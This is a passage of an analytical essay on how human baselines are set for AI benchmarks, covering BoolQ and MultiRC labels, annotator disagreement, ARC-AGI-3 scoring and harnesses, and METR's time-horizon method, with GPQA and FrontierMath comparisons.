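Some labels were clearly wrong. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the listed answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "yes". In MultiRC, a reading task, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" incorrect as answers to the same question. A careful reader loses marks on such items, while a trained system may have learned patterns in the data that lead to the expected answer.

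Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence did not support claims of superhuman language understanding, but accept that it doesn't prove people were better either. Brief training, poor pay and bad labels probably lowered the human scores, while selecting the better workers and taking a majority vote of their answers raised them. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether the human score of 89.8 is too high or too low for an ordinary English speaker.

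### Voting as a cure for carelessness

The best argument for voting is that a human baseline should measure what people are able to do, and a vote removes many careless mistakes. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion. Someone who knows that a woman on a beach is outdoors may still misclick, and four other voters will correct the mistake, as that person probably would on a second look. For questions like this, the vote estimates a careful individual's ability better than one hurried answer does. DeBERTa's 90.3 was also a combined result, from an ensemble of several models whose outputs Microsoft combined. The best single model scored 89.9, a tenth of a point above the human majority vote.

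This defence doesn't cover people who would give the same answer again after thinking about it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that trace most disagreement to causes such as ambiguity and context, not to carelessness. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's second clusters are also evidence against carelessness, because random slips would scatter the ratings without dividing them into two groups. In these cases the vote discards the minority's reading.

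Testers could find out which kind of disagreement they have by asking the same people twice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical framework that separates disagreement due to the question, the annotator and the particular attempt. A majority vote is a good remedy for disagreement due to the particular attempt.

### Scoring against the whole distribution

Several recent projects have stopped scoring answers against a single correct one. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, asked 117 people questions from nine benchmarks of social and common-sense reasoning. On average, their responses matched the official answers 69.7% of the time. On whether remarks were supportive, they matched 45% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a model's answers with the distribution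 of answers in a population, at least when the aim is to find out whether the model is human-*like*. They distinguish this from whether it is human-*level*, which depends on how many answers are correct.

In the simplest version of such a score, p is the share of people who answer "yes", p̂ is the model's prediction of that share, and the score is the average of |p − p̂| over all questions, so lower is better. If people split 60/40 and a model predicts that everyone will give the majority answer, it is off by 0.4, even though its answer would be correct under a majority vote. Ni and colleagues used this measure on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. Where people disagreed strongly, models that had learned to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than conventional versions of the same models. In 85% of the cases the researchers examined by hand, the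 reasoning models proceeded as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements, a recurring contest, scored systems only on how well they predicted either the distribution of answers or the answers of particular annotators. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains that one dataset came from the same Quora questions as the GLUE task, but people rated how closely two questions matched on a scale from −5 to 5.

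*Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses a majority vote for items on which people largely agree, and distance from the distribution of human answers for the rest. This compromise seems sensible because the two groups of items behave differently. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the average agreement between 13 models and a person whose answers the researchers had set aside fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided people.

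Measuring the distribution of answers takes far more people than finding the majority answer. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) warns that a distribution estimated from a limited number of annotators may differ from the population's. If the true split is 60/40, the standard error of the estimated share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or 22 percentage points, with five annotators, and still 8 points with Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's 39 annotators.

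A distribution is also a standard that no individual can meet, since a person who answers "yes" is as far from a 60/40 split as the overconfident model is. Predicting the split is a different skill from answering the question. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) find in *From Fallback to Frontline* that under common conditions, language models predict a group's overall opinion better than individual members of the group do. A fairer human baseline would be a second sample of people from the same population, because their distribution of answers would differ from the first only by chance.

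## A panel of the public as the standard in ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests on which the official human score has always been close to 100%. This figure was one person's score for the first set of puzzles, but for the two later sets it meant that at least two people from a panel had solved each puzzle. François Chollet published the first set in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series.

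The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or factual knowledge. The puzzles rely on ideas that children usually acquire before the age of four, such as the idea that objects persist. An answer counts only if every square is right, so scoring requires no judgement.

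### From one tester to "at least two people"

Two people attempted the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that one scored 97% and the other 98%, and that together they solved every puzzle. ARC Prize's leaderboard listed the 98% as the score of a "Human Panel", although it came from one person.

*H-ARC* (2024), by LeGris, Vong and colleagues, tested many more people and found a much lower average. Its 1,729 online workers solved an average of 76% of the public training puzzles and 64% of the public evaluation puzzles. About ten workers tried each puzzle, and for 99% of the evaluation puzzles at least one of them succeeded, so the human score is 64% for the average person but 99% by the pooled standard. The 64% isn't strictly comparable with the single tester's 98%, because the puzzles were different. The workers also had little reason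 to persist, since they earned $10 for trying five puzzles and at most $1 more for solving them.

When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) said that it kept "the same relative ease for humans". But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the next set, reports that people needed about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, compared with 30 in ARC-AGI-1. The official human score still rose from 98% to 100%, because its definition had changed. A score of 100% now meant that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts.

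That score could not have been lower than 100%, because ARC Prize selected the puzzles to be "100% solvable". It tested more than 400 people on a larger pool of candidate puzzles and rejected more than 300 puzzles that fewer than two people could solve.

The average tester's score is harder to establish. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the set, reports that 75% of the people who tried a test item solved it, but this average includes the easier training puzzles. ARC Prize uses 120 puzzles to rank commercial models. Usually nine or ten people tried each of these, and on average about 4.8 solved it, so the average success rate was at most about 53% (4.8/9).

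Machines matched people on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025 if the standard is the average tester's 53%, but they still haven't if it is the official 100%. That was when software from the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, as Chollet and Knoop's team confirmed. As of 20 November 2026, the best model listed in ARC Prize's *Results* was OpenAI's GPT-6.2, at 95.8%.

### How ARC Prize tested people on ARC-AGI-3

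ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 short games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal, and has to discover them by experiment. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

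ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting them for training or ability, and tested them in person in 90-minute sessions. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize paid participants $115 to $140 each, plus $5 for every game they finished. Testers asked participants to stop after 20 minutes on a game and cut them off after 30. Participants had one attempt at each game, because the study was meant to measure how people learn something new, but they could restart the level they were on.

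Some participants quickly abandoned hard games to look for easy ones. ARC Prize excluded their sessions because it thought they had probably misunderstood the payment scheme. They may have understood it, since every finished game paid the same $5 and quitting hard games is a sensible way to earn more. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure what people can do when they try, but it probably raised the human results. Sessions of 30 actions or fewer also didn't count as attempts, so people who gave up almost immediately don't appear among the failures.

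The 414 candidate games had to pass a test similar to the one used for ARC-AGI-2. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Games that failed went back to their developers for revision.

### From the second-best player to the median

ARC Prize scores a machine by how many actions it needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a actions, the machine's score for the level is

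(h / a)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third counts three times as much. A player who completes only the first eight levels of a nine-level game can score at most 36/45, or 80%. The final score is the average over all the games.

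At launch, h was the second-lowest number of actions any tester had needed for that level. ARC Prize chose the second-best player to exclude one exceptional run while keeping the standard high. But in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the best result impossible, however well the player did afterwards. According to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player on 14 April 2026.

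Suppose the second-best player finished a level in 12 actions, the median player in 20 and a machine in 24. The machine scores (12/24)², or 25%, under the old rule and (20/24)², or 69%, under the new one. The median player would have scored (12/20)², or 36%, under the old rule, so a machine that played like a typical successful person would have looked far below human level.

The median is also easier to reproduce, because the second-best result depends on how many people take part. Under the old rule, ARC Prize could have made its standard stricter just by testing more people. Suppose the action counts of successful players are spread evenly between 10 and 30. The second-best of ten such players will need 13.6 actions on average, and the second-best of fifty will need 10.8. The median will be close to 20 in both groups.

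According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the change of baseline and a higher limit on level scores together raised results by only 0.5 percentage points, for both people and machines. Machines had little to gain because the leading models scored below 1% at the time, mostly because they didn't finish levels, and an unfinished level scores zero under either baseline. It is less clear why people gained so little, given that the median player's score in the example rises from 36% to 100%.

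Part of the answer may be that the old and new rules often set the same baseline on the hardest levels. The new rule uses what ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* calls the "upper median". If four players complete a level, the third-best sets the baseline, but if only two or three complete it, the second-best does, as under the old rule. In five of the 25 public games, according to ARC Prize's figures, no more than three people completed the last level, which carries the most weight.

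The limit on level scores, which has the same purpose as the cap on Agent57's Atari scores, was originally 100%. The documentation and the text of *ARC-AGI-3* now set it at 115%, but the formula in the paper's April version limits the ratio h/a to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. The discrepancy matters little because the score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%.

### The players who didn't finish

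The "median player" is the median of the people who completed the level. Suppose ten people try a level and three complete it, in 15, 20 and 40 actions, so the baseline is 20. Under ARC Prize's formula, those three score 115% (the maximum), 100% and 25%, and the other seven score zero. The ten people average 24%, yet a machine must complete the level in 20 actions to earn the 100% that counts as human level.

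This is a selection effect, because measuring only the people who succeeded makes the group look better than it is. The effect grows as a game goes on, since players can't reach level six without completing level five. The baselines for the hardest levels, which count most, come from players who were good or patient enough to get that far.

ARC Prize published 342 recorded plays of the 25 public games and a table of how many people finished each game. The counts in the table add up to 145 finished plays, or 42%. One game accounts for 54 of the plays, and without it the proportion is 130 out of 288, or 45%. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games, which decide the official scores, harder than the public ones for both people and machines.

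The same table produces very different standards depending on how many people have to succeed.

| Standard | Public games it contains, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Common: everyone who played finished | 1 |
| Majority: more than half of the players finished | 6 |
| Pooled: at least two players finished | 25 |

The table can't be used to set a single-person standard. People played about nine games in a session, so the study doesn't show how many of the games any one person could finish.

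If 42% of players complete the last level of a game, matching the median finisher on that level means doing better than about 79% of everyone who played, counting those who didn't finish as worse.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the recorded plays to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure because it was defending its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the estimate fits the completion rate. Players who stopped early earned some points for the levels they had completed, while many who finished lost points for using more actions than the median. A commenter on an AI forum, momom2, made a rougher estimate of 40% to 80% from the paper's graphs.

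The abstract of *ARC-AGI-3* can easily mislead readers by contrasting humans, who "can solve 100% of the environments", with AI systems that "score below 1%". The first figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the second is one system's average efficiency score. Alberto went further in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary on that model's results, writing that people "reliably score >90%", almost twice OpenAI's estimate.

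Other researchers include people who fail in the human baseline. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness that presents games to models visually, compares models with people on several tests. For ARC-AGI-3, it uses the median of those who completed each level. For AI GameStore, another collection of games, it uses the median score of everyone who played, and for Baby Vision, a vision test, the average accuracy of 16 adults with university degrees. The paper's three "human" figures therefore come from quite different groups of people and ways of summarising their results.

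### What solvability can show

ARC Prize defends the 100% figure by saying that it describes what people can do and was never meant as an average score. Some members of the public finished each game with no training or instructions. A machine's failure therefore can't be explained by an impossible puzzle or a need for years of specialist study. For a benchmark meant to find tasks that people can do and machines can't, the first thing to establish is that some people can do them.

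The 100% also fits ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This is a pooled standard, because it covers every skill that at least one human can acquire. On this view, a machine that finishes fewer games than the panel as a whole still lacks some human ability, even if it beats every individual panellist.

Many players who failed a game may have been able to finish it if they had kept going, and the payment scheme gave them a reason to stop. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players could spend at least twenty on a game. In one nine-level game, only two of the fourteen players finished, but four others completed eight levels.

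All this supports the claim that people can solve the games but doesn't show how many people can. Suppose that only one person in ten could finish a certain game. The chance that at least two of ten randomly chosen players finish it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26

About a quarter of such games would therefore pass ARC Prize's filter. Those that passed would look easier than they are, because an average of 2.3 of the ten testers would have finished them, although only one in ten people can. With 414 candidates, and revised versions of games that failed at first, a few of the 135 remaining games may well be ones that most people would never finish.

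momom2 calls the comparison between "100%" and "below 1%" "basically p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The accusation is unfair, because ARC Prize published its rules, its formula and the recordings that let others check them, and the April change made the standard easier for machines to meet. But momom2 is right that the 100% says nothing about how many people succeed. ARC Prize could have avoided most of the confusion by printing the average tester's score next to the 100%.

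### One model, two harnesses

OpenAI wrote its July paper because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Its researchers found that ARC Prize's harness partly explained the low score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again from its past moves and a few brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A person tested this way would forget their reasoning after each move and eventually forget their earliest moves too.

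OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. The new score was within ten points of OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, but still far below 100%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize replied that it gives every model the same basic set-up, without company-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. This is a good argument about comparing models with each other but a much weaker one about comparing them with people, because a set-up can handicap every model equally relative to people, who kept their memories throughout.

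When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarised long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the 55 private games it uses to test commercial models.

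| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at its highest without it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

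With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra surpassed the human baseline for efficiency, needing fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. This is more impressive because the baseline includes only people who completed the level. With the standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, well above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester, and Astra played harder games. At its medium setting, however, it scored only 38.6% with that harness. Astra's setting therefore determines whether it beats the average tester, while reaching the official 100% also depends on the harness.

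The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results published on 4 December in which OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter. With the standard harness, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

ARC Prize has a better reason to distrust harnesses that people design for particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University that raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its designers had worked with three other public games. A harness like this may contain much human intelligence about how to play, so it would be a mistake to credit the result to the model. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no strategies for the games. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, labeled separately.

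### What equal conditions would require

The psychologist Chaz Firestone suggests how to decide which of these set-ups can be fairly compared with people. *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) applies the distinction between competence and performance to machines, which may have an ability but fail a test because its design keeps them from showing it. Firestone therefore recommends "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers give machines the limits people have, give people the limits machines have, or adapt the task to each.

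Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou took the second approach in an experiment on pictures that fool image-recognition programs. Some of these pictures look like meaningless patterns to people, yet a program confidently labels them as ordinary objects. The program, however, could choose only from a fixed list of labels, whereas people can say whatever they like. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose labels too, people tended to pick the same ones as the program, so much of the apparent difference came from the form of the question.

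ARC Prize says that people and machines received "identical information", including the same general prompt and the same list of available actions. But the people saw a coloured picture, while the models received text in which 4,096 symbols stood for the cells. A person playing from that text would do terribly. Giving each player a suitable format is an example of Firestone's third approach, and it is fairer than giving both the same format. By the same reasoning, letting a model keep its thoughts between moves doesn't give it an unfair advantage, because people do this without special equipment.

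Some harnesses give machines more than people had. In one of ARC Prize's tests, Astra could write and run computer programs, and it built a maze solver and a tool for predicting the movements of guards. The human testers didn't even have a notepad. ARC Prize says that such results describe the model and its tools together. Researchers could make the comparison fair by removing the tools, which would measure performance without them, or by giving the testers similar ones, which would measure performance with them.

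People and machines also need matching instructions and practice. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, showed how much these can matter in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2022). He re-examined experiments on sentences such as "The letters that the girl beside the windows holds are old", where "holds" has to agree with "girl", not the nearer "windows", and "are" with "letters". Earlier research had found language models less reliable than people on the hardest of these sentences.

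The people in those experiments, however, had received instructions and training, while the models had seen only the sentences. Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, which was much less preparation than the people had received. The models then did better than the people, and they also handled more deeply nested sentences than people had been tested on. When Lampinen reanalyzed the human data, he found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

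ARC-AGI-3 avoids that mistake, because people and models both start each private game without instructions or practice. But their limits differ. People had up to 30 minutes per game, while a model can reason for as long as its operators will pay, since only actions count. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, a rule that did not apply to the human testers. Completing the level at that point would have earned the model only 4%, but being stopped also prevents it from scoring on any later level.

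Counting actions is a choice about which resource matters. *ARC-AGI-3* calls it "opinionated" and defends it as a way to measure how much experience a player needs to learn. Comparing money spent gives a different result. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished.

Previous experience is the hardest condition to equalise. The human testers had never seen an ARC-AGI-3 game. Many had presumably played other video games, though ARC Prize tried to avoid resemblances to existing ones. A model may have trained on huge numbers of puzzles made to resemble a benchmark, even if the private games stayed secret. ARC Prize thinks this happened with the first two ARC-AGI sets, whether or not the developers intended it. In one test on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain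 numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

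## Skilled professionals as the standard in METR's time horizons

ARC Prize's testers needed no training and had at most half an hour for each game. Professional work takes trained people much longer, and a percentage score on a set of professional tasks doesn't show whether a machine solved the small ones or the large ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. This differs from the time the model spends working, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

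### Human time as a unit of difficulty

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first released in March 2025. They credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with the idea of rating an AI by the time limit within which it outperforms most experts. Nearly all of their tasks, which came from three sets, were about software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

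| Set | Tasks | Human time per task | Who provided the human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR's own staff |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Hired professionals, timed until they succeeded |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Hired professionals, told to score as high as possible in 8 hours |

One of the shortest tasks is to pick the shell script out of four files, which takes about three seconds. A task of about an hour is to infer rules from examples of converted data and write a program that applies them. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every task.

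The sets add up to 170 tasks, although Kwa and colleagues give the total as 169 when they describe the human times. Those times come from more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The hired professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than other people.

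Kwa and colleagues combined several people's times on a task by taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Suppose five people try a task, two fail, and the others finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The task's length is then ∛(30 × 60 × 120) = 60 minutes. The ordinary average would be 70, because it gives more weight to the slowest person. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted models' success better. Every RE-Bench task instead counts as eight hours long, and a model succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

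METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to the results. Written without logarithms, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is 50%, whatever the value of β.

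A model with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.86 would have a predicted chance of success of 1 / (1 + 0.5^0.86), or 64%, on the 60-minute task above. The chance falls to 36% for a four-hour task and 23% for an eight-hour one. It reaches 80% only for tasks of 24 minutes or less, a fifth of the model's horizon. That fraction is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%.

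GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, which METR added in a later version of the paper, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months (207 days) over the whole period.

Human time predicts a model's success only roughly. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, but according to METR, it always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. It found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for machines. A rise in a model's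 horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

### Failed attempts and missing times

On the very short tasks, METR's staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. On the two larger sets, HCAST and RE-Bench, the hired professionals succeeded in 286 of 558. METR had no successful timed attempt for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated how long a person would need from similar tasks and from the informal runs staff had done to check that each task was possible.

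Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving failed attempts out of the human times. Measuring how people's chance of success rises with time would have taken far more attempts. They also thought that many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or lack of the right expertise. The payment scheme added to the problem, because a contractor could earn more by abandoning a hard task for an easier one, as some of ARC Prize's testers did.

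Boredom is a good reason to discard an attempt, but lack of expertise is a more doubtful one, since a machine can lack expertise too. If METR discards attempts by everyone who didn't know enough to finish, the reference population becomes "people who can do this task", which is a different group for each task. The standard across all the tasks is then similar to a pooled one, since each task has been completed by someone but probably nobody could complete them all.

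Leaving out failures has the same selection effect as in ARC-AGI-3. Hard tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional, so a model that completes one gets too little credit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and are less confident in the lengths of the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

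METR also fitted the same curve to the contractors' successes and failures, which gave them a time horizon of about an hour and a half, although it had paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. By that measure, o3, at 110 minutes, was already ahead of the professionals in 2025. Kwa and colleagues reject the comparison because they think the incentive to give up made the human figure artificially low. The figure probably is too low, but nobody knows by how much. METR therefore uses people to set the scale for its horizons, but hasn't established where those people fall on it.

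In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticized the choice of people, calling them an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of the researchers' peers. The sample is certainly small, with 286 successes across about 80 tasks, or between three and four per task. The bias is harder to judge. Unusually able contractors finish sooner than average engineers would, which shortens the measured task times and lowers the models' horizons. But the contractors were also unfamiliar with the work, which lengthens the times and raises the horizons.

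### Newcomers and maintainers

To find out how much familiarity with the code matters, METR gave models and contractors real tasks from one of its own code repositories. The repository's maintainers, who knew the code well, had already timed themselves on these tasks. They then graded the results by hand, as they would a colleague's work.

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's mark out of 1 |
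|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (on a slightly different version) | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the work on Issue 8 still needed minor changes before the maintainers could accept it. Some contractors had to look up what the repository's tools were for. The models already had this information but struggled with the wider context. Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten files, yet no model completed it in about 30 attempts. The models' results were roughly what METR's curve would predict from the contractors' times, and much worse than it would predict from the maintainers'. Four tasks are too few to establish the ratio, but they show that the same task can count as five minutes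 or ninety minutes long, depending on who does it.

METR tells readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelance contractor two hours, and warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do work that takes an experienced employee a day. Its tasks are self-contained, which narrows the gap between newcomers and experienced employees, but the contractors still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information.

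The choice of people affects the rate of progress less than it affects the horizons, because the formula uses human time only in the ratio t/h. If a different group took a tenth as long on every task, every t and every model's h would shrink tenfold. A horizon of 120 minutes would become 12 minutes, but horizons would take just as long to double. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, an error as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

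This works only if the error is the same for short and long tasks. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, it relied on other people's guesses about how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. The guesses implied an average of about 4 minutes for the easiest problems, but METR's contractors took 33 minutes on the four they tried. For problems of one to four hours, the guesses roughly matched the contractors' times. Underestimating the time for only the easy problems lowered the weaker models' horizons and made progress look faster. The doubling time was about 70 days, against 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks, and Kwa and colleagues think the guesses may explain part of the difference.

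The same thing could happen within METR's own set if it assigned its best contractors to its hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

### Timing the longest tasks

Long tasks are the hardest to time. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The new set changed the time horizons of the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of a version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The horizon's doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

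By March the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do all but a few of the tasks, so they gave little evidence of where its ability ended. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

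METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

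In one of the tasks that require judgement, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR needs people both to do such tasks and to mark them, and the markers may disagree. In the earlier experiment with METR's repository, different maintainers' marks correlated at about 0.9, but contractors' marks correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6.

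Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks of 32 hours each would take 3,200 hours, more than all the attempts in the 2025 paper combined. At $143.61 an hour, the engineer's salary that Kwa and colleagues use in their cost comparison, this would cost about $460,000. If half the attempts failed, as they did before, METR would have to pay about twice as much to time the same number of successful attempts.

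OpenAI has reported much lower success rates on its own work. In its *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of the research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight. They did far better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for the systems that serve models to users (25%). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam treats figures like these as evidence that METR's chart badly overstates the length of the real research tasks that AI can do.

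Naam is right that the two sets of hours aren't interchangeable, but they may not conflict as much as they seem. Suppose a model has a horizon of 24 hours in contractors' time. If people who know a project are 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, that horizon is 1.3 to 4.8 hours in insiders' time. OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks in that range. This illustration is rough, because the ratio comes from four small jobs and METR chose most of its tasks to need little background knowledge. OpenAI's tasks are also likely to be messier than METR's. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or a changing environment, and found that each additional kind lowered models' success by about eight percentage points. Their tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and they thought writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15.

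### Specialists, teams and best attempts

METR's "skilled professional" is one of several ways to define an expert. GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has two human baselines. People who held or were studying for doctorates in the relevant field got 65% right. Equally qualified people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent more than half an hour on each question with full web access. GPT-4 got 39% in the original experiments, which put it above the people from other fields and well below the specialists. Both groups could be called experts, so a claim that a model has reached "expert level" on such questions needs to specify the expert's field.

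The research group Epoch AI tested teams instead of individuals in 2025. About 40 specialists and strong mathematics students formed eight teams and spent four and a half hours on 23 problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%, more than the average team but less than the teams combined. Epoch AI then guessed that the right human figure for the full collection was between 30% and 50%, since the contest had used an unusual mix of problems and people might have done better with more time. The contest doesn't show what individuals would have scored, because a team can divide the problems among its members and each team included at least one specialist whom the others could consult.

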